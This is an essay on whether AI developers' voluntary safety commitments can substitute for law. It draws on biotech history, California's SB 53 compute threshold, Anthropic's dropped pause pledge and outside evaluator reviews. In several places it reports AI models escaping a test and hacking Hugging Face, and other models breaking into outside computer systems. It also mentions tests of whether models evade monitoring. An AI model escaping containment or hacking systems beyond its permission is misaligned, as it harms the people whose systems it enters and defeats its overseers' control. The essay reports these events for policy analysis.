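Experts can loosen their own rules in weeks, just as they can tighten them. The NIH guidelines started out strict in 1976, and most later changes loosened them. The NIH eased them in January 1979 and again a year later. In 1981 David Baltimore and the Stanford biologist Allan Campbell proposed making the remaining rules voluntary. The NIH's advisory committee at first favored a version of this. In 1982, after hearing from the public, it kept the rules compulsory for laboratories with NIH grants but eased them again.

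The NIH's relaxation of its 1976 containment rules is probably the best historical evidence for expert-led norms. The feared hazards had not appeared, and a statute that specified the 1976 containment levels might have forced biologists to keep using airlocks for harmless experiments until Congress amended it. Outsiders could also tell that the biologists were not just serving their own interests, because scientists had discussed the new evidence at open workshops, the NIH had published its proposals for comment, and several other countries relaxed their rules at about the same time.

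A developer that relaxes its own AI policy may be the only party that has seen the evidence. It may also have a reason unrelated to evidence, such as a competitor catching up. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026, outsiders could not check its reasons the way biologists abroad could check the NIH's. One remedy is to make loosening harder than tightening. SB 53 does a little of this by requiring a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, though the requirement applies to stricter rules as well as weaker ones.

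### Trying a rule before enacting it

Wildeford argues that voluntary commitments are a normal first stage of regulation. A few companies adopt internal policies. Governments and the wider industry then agree on broad goals, companies work out how to meet them, and the methods that work become best practice. If too few companies follow them, legislators can write them into law, knowing they are at least workable. Courts may act sooner, because a judge in a negligence case often asks what careful companies in the industry already do.

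California's SB 53 made AI safety frameworks compulsory two years after the first one appeared. The legislature wrote in its findings that the major developers had voluntarily made these frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

Wildeford's historical example is weaker, because much of aviation's trial period took place under a statute. He writes that airlines' voluntary safety practices later became the foundation for the rules of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and City Journal counts about 50 years from the Wright brothers to the FAA. But Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, when American passenger airlines had barely begun. Under the act, the Commerce Department licensed pilots and certified aircraft. Aviation businesses had asked for the law because they thought the public would not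 fly without it.

A voluntary trial is a good way to learn what a practice costs, but it may provide little evidence about whether the practice prevents rare disasters. If AI developers faced a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe each year and a new kind of test halved it, the chance of going three years without a catastrophe would rise only from about 94 percent to 97 percent. Three years without one would therefore be almost no evidence that the test worked. The companies that volunteer are also likely to be those that find the practice cheap, so a trial can make a rule look easier to follow than it would be for other companies.

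Wildeford himself raises a more basic problem. Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after a dam at Austin collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people, but a large enough AI accident would leave nobody able to write the improved rule. He also doubts that there is time for the usual sequence. Aviation had decades to develop its standards, and he expects AI to need stronger measures soon. This seems right for practices that guard against a disaster too large to recover from. For lesser harms, such as a chatbot's bad advice, trial and error is still a sensible way to find a rule.

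### A threshold of 10^26 operations

Gavoor complains that in legislation "technical definitions expire", and SB 53 contains a good example. Most of its requirements apply to "frontier models", which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at a task. A developer therefore cannot stay under the threshold by training a modest model and then improving it heavily.

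Computing power serves as a stand-in for capability because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, and a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. But the stand-in fails when developers learn to get the same capability from less computing. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. A model that took 3 × 10^26 operations in the first year would take 10^26 in the second. It would be just as dangerous but would no longer exceed the threshold.

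Something like this has happened. On December 4, 2026, 11 months after SB 53 took effect, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, quotes the company as adding that many "used considerably less". The post also reports a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic was counting operations much as SB 53 does.

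Outsiders had generally guessed too high. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN's post, had estimated that one family of Claude models took 3 × 10^26 operations. He now thinks some of them were below the line, which would make his estimate at least three times too high for those models. This information gap made the definition problem worse, because legislators and outside analysts were discussing where to draw the line without knowing which side the leading models fell on.

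Anthropic could still be covered by SB 53 despite the disclosure, because "most" leaves room for some larger models, and a company that has trained even one frontier model counts as a frontier developer. But several duties depend on the individual model. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report serious incidents involving frontier models. For other models, SB 53 only encourages it to report incidents. A developer could therefore release the most capable model in the world without having to publish a transparency report, if it had trained the model efficiently enough. It might well publish one anyway, but doing so would again be voluntary.

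The section on whistleblowers holds up better. Employees who work on these risks at a frontier developer may report a catastrophic danger from any of the developer's general-purpose models, regardless of how much computing went into it. Legislators didn't need to set a computing threshold there because no one had to work out in advance which models the section would cover.

#### How the law keeps its definitions current

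The legislators expected the threshold to become outdated. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must assess whether the definitions still cover models and developers at the frontier. It must consider, among other things, whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify this. But the department can only recommend changes to the legislature, which would have to pass another bill to make them. If that bill followed SB 53's timetable, a change recommended in January 2027 would take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted to make it immediate.

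A legislature can let a state agency update a law's definitions and limits. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 1047 describes proposed amendments that would have let a state body update the bill's main definition from 2027. In December 2026, California's attorney general and a state senator introduced a bill to limit the share of computing power that the largest developers can devote to self-improving AI. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), a state office would adjust the limits every quarter. A statute's definitions stay fixed when legislators keep the power to change them. Legislators often keep it because a threshold decides which companies a law affects, but they can delegate it.

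Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem by itself. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the investor David Sacks objected to a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 operations because it would eventually cover much smaller companies. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross any fixed threshold, while the leading ones may need less computing to stay ahead. A single threshold can then both cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. SB 53 limits the first error by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

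#### Would experts have picked a better measure?

Experts writing a private rule would also have to measure capability. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

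Kaplan answered the following month. According to Faisal, Kaplan's main evidence came partly from OpenAI's figures. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had almost the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than all three, which should have made it the most capable, but it scored only 137. A cap on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. It might also have pushed developers to do less pretraining and more reinforcement learning, a loophole that SB 53's definition closes.

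No legislature would have found this flaw so quickly, so the exchange supports the case for expert-led norms. But the flawed measure came from a leading expert, and the legislators had chosen one that was better in at least this respect. Kaplan instead proposes combining a measure of capability after all training with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This combination would probably track danger better than any single number, but it would be much harder for an outsider to check, so he wants independent auditors inside the companies.

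A law can define something badly for reasons other than the pacing problem. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. SB 53 did not cover the hack, and Wiener now calls that a mistake (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A likely reason for the gap is that losing control of a model counts as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. The legislature knew of the danger, since the same law lists hacking and loss of control among its concerns, but it had passed a narrow law after the veto of a broader one. That August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

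### Weaker agencies

In most technical fields, Congress writes a general duty into law, and an agency fills in the details and revises them. Gavoor argues that the Supreme Court has made this harder. In 2024 the Court ended Chevron deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. That year it also made old rules easier for new companies to challenge, and gave defendants a right to a jury in some cases where an agency seeks fines. A new AI agency with a vaguely worded statute could spend years in court over the extent of its powers.

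Together with the problem of expiring definitions, this puts Congress in a difficult position, because a precise number goes out of date and companies can challenge a general phrase in court. This may be the strongest argument for private rules in the United States, since even a fast and well-informed agency could lose such a case.

It has limits, because Congress can still state plainly that an agency may set and change a threshold, and the Court has said that judges should respect such a delegation. States are also less exposed. California's attorney general, for example, enforces SB 53 by suing in court, which doesn't require a federal agency's powers. Private rules have their own legal problems. Gavoor identifies antitrust law as the main limit on them, since an agreement among competitors to delay their next models could look like a conspiracy to restrict supply.

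The premise that courts have made regulation less likely also undermines part of the defense, because companies seem to restrain themselves more when they expect regulation. Developers with less to fear from regulators have less reason to write strict rules or keep to them. Gavoor may be right that self-regulation will fill the space the agencies leave, but it could be weaker than the kind he has in mind. His proposal that the government prefer suppliers who meet private benchmarks would help, because it gives companies a reason to comply that doesn't depend on the threat of regulation.

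### Britain's legal duty to notify

If statutory rules fit science badly, British molecular biology should have suffered after 1978. From August of that year, the Health and Safety (Genetic Manipulation) Regulations required anyone planning genetic manipulation to notify both the Health and Safety Executive and an expert committee, the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group. The rule covered companies as well as universities, whereas the NIH could directly penalize only its own grantees.

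British biologists complained that strict containment held up work that colleagues abroad could already do. But the delays came mainly from the containment standards, which experts set and soon relaxed. Sydney Brenner, one of the Asilomar organizers, devised a way to rate an experiment by how likely a piece of DNA was to reach a person, become active there and do damage. The advisory group adopted the approach in about 1979, and many experiments moved to lower containment. Parliament did not have to act, because the regulations required people to report their work but did not fix the containment levels.

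British genetics research appears to have stayed productive under the regulations. In 1984 Alec Jeffreys, at Leicester, invented DNA fingerprinting using cloned pieces of human DNA. Two years later Greg Winter and his colleagues in Cambridge engineered mouse antibodies to be more like human ones, which became the basis for many drugs. British companies appeared later than American ones, but that is hard to blame on the law, because Genentech was already two years old when the regulations took effect and Britain had much less venture capital.

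Britain is only one country, and its biologists might have achieved even more without the regulations. Its law was also light, since notifying an official is easier than getting a license. Still, its experience suggests that a legal duty need not obstruct a fast-moving science, though a statute that fixed the containment levels in 1978 would have been more likely to.

### Technical detail and the need for a law

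The British system placed expert rules within a legal duty. Experts can write the technical detail of legally binding rules, so their expertise does not make law unnecessary, though defenders of self-governance often conclude that it does. In the United States, a private association writes fire codes, which bind builders because state officials adopt them into law, as Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Freedman note in their article for Fathom. *Regulatory Markets* observes more broadly that almost every government effort to regulate AI has relied on technical standards bodies outside government. Mueller and Yoo want such bodies to develop voluntary standards through an open process that includes people outside the industry. Those standards could either supply the content of a law or replace one.

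SB 53 works partly in this way. A large developer writes its own framework, chooses its own tests and can change both whenever it likes, so it keeps nearly all the speed and flexibility that defenders of self-governance value. But it has to follow what it has written, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The argument that no law is needed also assumes that developers will follow their own rules when doing so is expensive, and that the choices in those rules are mostly technical. The second assumption holds for some problems. Hadfield and Freedman describe how railroad companies agreed among themselves on standard time and track gauges, which was in every company's interest once the others had agreed. Deciding how much danger to impose on other people is different, as Alexander Capron told the biologists at Asilomar. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than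 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Knowing how to train models doesn't help anyone decide whether the casualty threshold should be 50 or 5, and a company that would have to pay to meet the stricter threshold is poorly placed to make that decision.

California may soon set more of the detailed rules itself. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations for the state, rather than companies, to write baseline safety standards, with independent testing throughout a model's development. *Trust but Verify* warns that acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed. How well California avoids both problems will depend on whether the people who write its standards can see the companies' evidence and change a standard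 without waiting for a new bill.

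## Do AI developers keep their voluntary commitments?

Leaving AI safety to the developers works only if they follow their own rules even when doing so hurts their business. So far they have mostly kept promises to publish information and join shared projects, and a few leading companies have done much more. They have been less reliable about promises that would slow them down or lose them customers. Outsiders can't tell whether developers have kept some important promises, such as protecting models from theft.

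### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

In May 2024, 16 companies, including Samsung, China's Zhipu, France's Mistral and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to manage severe risks, to be accountable for doing so, and to give outsiders enough information to judge them. Each would publish a safety framework with limits on risk that it set itself and could change, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those limits.

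The frameworks contain the most detailed promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the oldest, and its history is the best test of whether a developer will keep a promise when doing so hurts its business.

### Sixteen companies, thirty indicators

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check of the 2023 commitments. It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. For example, the commitment to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft became three indicators: secure storage, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees can access the weights.

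A company earned a point only if it had itself published evidence of compliance by the end of 2024. Leaks, news reports and outside analyses did not count. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
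|---|---|---|
| Content provenance | Mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can identify them | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests | 64% |
| Societal risks | Do research on safety and privacy, and protect children | 55% |
| Information sharing | Tell other companies and governments about dangers | 53% |
| Red-teaming | Have insiders and outsiders try to make models do harm | 35% |
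| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as cancer and climate change | 35% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find weaknesses | 34% |
| Model-weight security | Protect unreleased models from theft | 17% or 23% |

The two figures in the last row differ only because Wang and colleagues give Palantir no points for security in one place and full marks in another. The top score is inflated, because half of the companies did not make models that produce sound or images, and most of these got full marks for having nothing to label. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 percent, which is still the best result for any commitment.

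The average company scored 53 percent overall. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), Amazon and Meta (67 each), and IBM (53). Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed the commitments only five months before the cutoff.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the September group. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, and the other companies averaged 41 percent. The two comparisons are nearly the same, because the forum's six members were all the July signers except Inflection. Inflection scored only 37 percent, no better than the weakest of the September signers, so signing early does not seem to explain the higher scores. The forum's members may have scored higher because of their size, or because they were already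 doing much of what they promised. Membership also raised their scores directly, since it was the main way to earn one of the points for information sharing.

### What public evidence can show

The scores could understate what the companies did. Only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything, so a company could fulfill the other seven privately and still score zero on them. This matters most for model-weight security, where a low score is better evidence that outsiders can't check the promise than that companies broke it. Developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent theft of their main product and good reasons not to describe their defenses in detail, so actual compliance is probably higher than 17 or 23 percent.

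The scores could also overstate compliance, because the promises were so vague that Wang and colleagues often gave credit for any constructive step. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues were stricter with Salesforce, which cited its program of rewards for reporting security flaws but got no credit because it had not said that the program covered its AI systems.

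A bigger problem is that the scores don't show whether the promises changed the companies' conduct. The researchers' automated search covered conduct since the start of 2023, so a company could in principle earn a point for something it did before it signed. Every company earned the point for reporting its models' capabilities, which also serves as advertising. The study is therefore good evidence of how closely the companies' public conduct matched their promises, but weak evidence that the promises improved it. Wang and colleagues recommend that signers report after six months on what they did for each commitment, partly to find this out.

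### The 2026 grades

For the more recent *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, reviewers graded nine developers on their frameworks and safety practices generally. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that the reviewers used public data and information from the companies, and that Anthropic came first with a C+. No company got an A in any of the six categories. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, although xAI and Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments.

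A company can get a bad grade without breaking a promise, because the index also covers many things that no company promised to do. The institute also campaigns for stricter control of AI, and Mistral objects that the institute's approach penalizes companies that let customers download and adapt their models. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes Mistral's reply that it is also risky to let a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone.

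The reviewers also point out that between 2024 and 2026, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models and began to seek defense partnerships. Whether or not democracies should have good military AI, the bans lasted only until the companies wanted defense customers.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The most important promise to lapse was in the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023. The policy described levels of dangerous capability and the safety measures each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those measures in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the old wording,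 which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped this commitment. AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026) describes the main replacements as public safety roadmaps and a risk report every three to six months. The new policy still allows for a pause, but Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* (2026) points out that the company's leaders must first decide, roughly, both that Anthropic is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. If Anthropic were in second place, it would have no commitment to pause, however dangerous its models seemed.

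Anthropic said its competitors had not made the same promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also argues in the new policy that the world could become less safe if careful developers stop while careless ones continue. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited the lack of effective regulation.

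The argument about careless competitors is reasonable, but it was just as good in 2023, when no competitor had promised to pause either. Anthropic probably had more to lose by 2026. A pause was a distant possibility when it made the promise, but now it might have meant losing its position. An Anthropic board member described the change as no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to break free once he heard the Sirens, and Anthropic gave up a promise meant to bind it in the same way.

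A more sympathetic reading is that, if Anthropic's leaders had concluded they would not pause alone, it was more honest to say so than to leave in place a promise they expected to break. They also announced the change publicly.

Whether this broke a promise depends on what one thought the promise was. Anthropic withdrew it before publicly reaching a point where it would have had to stop. But in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical review of the change, Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now think no developer's safety promises are worth anything. The difference between withdrawing a promise and breaking it would matter little to a legislator who had voted against a bill because of the old policy. If a company can withdraw a promise whenever keeping it becomes burdensome, the promise offers little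 protection in the cases it was written for.

Anthropic's reasoning also weakens the case for self-governance. If one developer can't hold back while the others are free to continue, only an agreement or a law that binds all of them will work. The company seems to accept this. Semafor notes that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

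#### "Not a safe AI company"

The criticism grew as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. On November 18, 2026, the day before the sale, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a statement that ended by calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), the organizers accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage while also warning about it, dropping its commitment to pause, and lobbying to weaken safety bills. More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by November 24, according to the center's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

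The signers included Nobel laureates and people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Such a mixed group shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but many of its members would disagree about what a safe company should do instead. *The MisAnthropic Statement* is accurate about the pause, but it also accuses the company of having "quietly" weakened its pledges, and the February change was not made quietly. One signer, Max Tegmark, chairs the Future of Life Institute, whose index had ranked Anthropic first of nine companies four months earlier. That ranking is consistent with thinking that even the best of the nine is unsafe.

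Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic made a small pause anyway, delaying the training of its next model by six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay would give the company time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to safety and related projects, and that Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay.

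This is real restraint, and it counts against the view that Anthropic will never let safety interfere with business. But six weeks is short, and investors do not seem to have minded. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. Anthropic was also free to choose the length of the delay and the conditions for ending it, and the old commitment was supposed to remove that freedom.

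### Checks on a developer that judges itself

Under a voluntary framework, the developer usually decides whether its model has crossed a dangerous threshold, although it stands to lose money if the answer is yes. Outside evaluators, employees and the public can challenge that judgment, but each depends partly on the developer for information.

#### Outside evaluators

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, has reviewed several parts of Anthropic's risk reports. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR replied in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

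The next disagreement was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In August the company said publicly that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version of the report, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

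The public wording was not false, but readers could not tell from it how close the company was to the line. Because Anthropic wrote both versions, only someone with access to the private one could point out the difference.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published that November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not describing her own investigation, went further, writing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

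METR could publish this disagreement but had no power to act on it. From August to October, Anthropic voluntarily let METR see internal data and interview researchers, but it could decline individual requests. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic cofounder responsible for the scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but acknowledged that Anthropic's redactions made them harder to check. METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

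The terms have varied between reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a smaller review in October, was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic asked for no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. This speaks well of Anthropic, but readers shouldn't have to depend on a company's good behavior to learn that an evaluator disagrees with it.

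#### Employees who speak up

Evaluators need employees who will explain what the data mean, so a dispute at OpenAI matters beyond the people involved. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate how its agents came to break into Hugging Face in July 2026, and METR published its findings in late August. On October 9, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

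ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of the firings. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

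Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled. Companies need rules about secrets, and employees can break them with good intentions. But even if OpenAI is right, its other employees now know that a mistake in dealing with an evaluator can get them fired, and they may not know what counts as a mistake. The researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors into the company, but those monitors will be less useful if employees are afraid to talk to them.

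#### Public reporting

Anthropic's new policy relies heavily on public reports, and these do reveal embarrassing things. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the August report, notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens a model's requests or answers. The gap affected protection against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this, but during those months it thought the safeguard was in place, and nobody outside the company was in a position to warn it.

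The August report was also 186 pages long, so most readers will rely on a few specialists to judge whether it is sound. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, could request an outside review. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* noted after the August report was published that the trust had not requested one.

### Which promises last

Developers most reliably keep promises that also help their business. Describing a model's capabilities, for example, attracts customers. Labeling AI-generated images is easier when much of the industry uses a common standard, and six of the eight companies that made image-generating models sat on the steering committee of the group that developed one.

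AI developers can also keep a promise that is specific and has a deadline. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building a system that could find ways around the company's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it paid to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on October 6, almost three months early. Anthropic judged its own success, but it had said in advance how it would do so, which makes the claim easier to challenge. The promise was also to build something useful, and Anthropic lost little by keeping it.

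Companies can easily neglect a vague promise, even one that would cost little to keep. None of the 16 companies in the 2025 study earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, though any of them could have afforded to help. Nobody had specified what would count as helping, so a company that did nothing had not clearly broken its promise.

Developers have been worst at keeping promises to give something up, including the bans on military work and the commitment to pause. Companies would behave this way if they weighed what they would lose through restraint against the threat of a law, but competition would produce the same pattern, and Anthropic gave competition as its reason. A stronger threat of legislation might be enough to revive the promises if the problem is that the threat is weak. But if the problem is competition, a company that wants to keep its promise may still drop it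 unless something binds its competitors too.

The case for self-governance is therefore weakest for the promises that matter most in an emergency. Anthropic replaced its commitment to stop with commitments to publish, which are much easier for companies to keep. Publishing can help others decide whether a developer should stop, but someone still needs the power to stop it. It is too early to tell whether the developers that signed a new White House accord in September 2026 will keep its promises any better.

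## Have AI developers' promises taken the place of law?

The United States has no federal law on the safety of the most capable AI models. Six companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026, but it carries no penalties. The accord probably did not prevent a federal law, because the president opposed one and Congress could not agree on one, though it looks like the kind of promise that critics say developers make to keep the government out. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have turned some of the same promises into legal duties. The critics' accusation would become much stronger if Congress overrode those state laws without passing a comparable federal law.

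### From ethics washing to capture

Critics were accusing the AI industry of using ethics to avoid regulation several years before the companies promised to guard against catastrophes. In a 2018 essay, *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, the technology-policy scholar Ben Wagner argued that much of the industry's talk about ethics served this purpose. Critics called this "ethics washing", by analogy with companies that "greenwash" their pollution. Google made itself easy to criticize in 2019, when it appointed a council to advise it on AI ethics and dissolved it nine days later after employees protested against one of the members.

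When ethics guidelines for AI written for the European Commission came out in April 2019, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger wrote that industry was cultivating ethical debates to buy time and delay effective regulation. He was one of four ethicists in the group of 52 that wrote the guidelines. He had helped to draft a list of uses of AI that Europe should rule out, including governments' scoring of their citizens, but the final guidelines described such uses only as "critical concerns".

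If the guidelines were meant to hold off a binding law, they did so for two years. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the version that passed in 2024 bans social scoring. Metzinger could reply that the law would have come sooner or been stricter without the guidelines, but nobody can check this. Still, the existence of a weak code clearly doesn't show that it forestalled a law.

The broader accusation is regulatory capture, which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) defines as a process by which the regulated industry comes to dominate its regulators or legislators. The paper quotes the economist George Stigler's view that "regulation is acquired by the industry". Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, list 27 mechanisms of capture in AI, from lobbying to bribery. One is ethics washing, which roughly means posing as a guardian of ethics or safety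 without doing anything meaningful.

Birhane and colleagues developed the list over ten months of weekly meetings and then looked for the mechanisms in 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of them in a private forum, and the other 75 were Reuters articles from around the time of three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025. Two people read each article. The team found 249 instances of capture, and none in 11 of the Reuters articles. The most common kinds were shaping public debate and evading existing laws. The team also found a justification for the companies' position in 49 articles, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

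These counts depend heavily on judgment. The two readers initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35, though they settled their differences by discussion. The counts also depend on which articles were chosen, since lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the forum's articles but 3 percent of those from Reuters. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

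Some of the mechanisms are also not capture in Stigler's sense. A company that breaks a privacy law, for example, has not taken over the regulator. The list also includes a consortium that sets standards without other stakeholders, which would arguably cover the biologists at Asilomar. Calling this capture assumes that such standards do harm. The study is good evidence that AI companies try to influence policy in many ways, but it can't show whether their promises prevented a law.

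### Four layers of control

In the weeks before the accord, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems, and an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk then all said that AI development needed to slow down.

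On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

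1. controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether people fix the problems they find;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
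4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that problems are fixed.

This is roughly how banks organize their risk management, and it is more specific about who does what than the 2023 White House commitments were. But the reports go to the company's board, not to the government or the public. The fourth layer is also weaker at a company like Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and can replace the directors who are supposed to be independent of him.

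The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, nobody announced a way to enforce it. If a company breaks a public promise, the Federal Trade Commission can still sue it over deceptive claims, and shareholders can sue over misleading ones. But Duball points out that Trump didn't include the commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

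The signatories of the 2026 text also wrote that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The 2023 commitments had gone a little further and treated a law as the expected outcome, since they were to last until regulations replaced them. Tech Policy Press' *How tech companies can make recent AI commitments count* warned at the time that American legislation "may be a long time coming".

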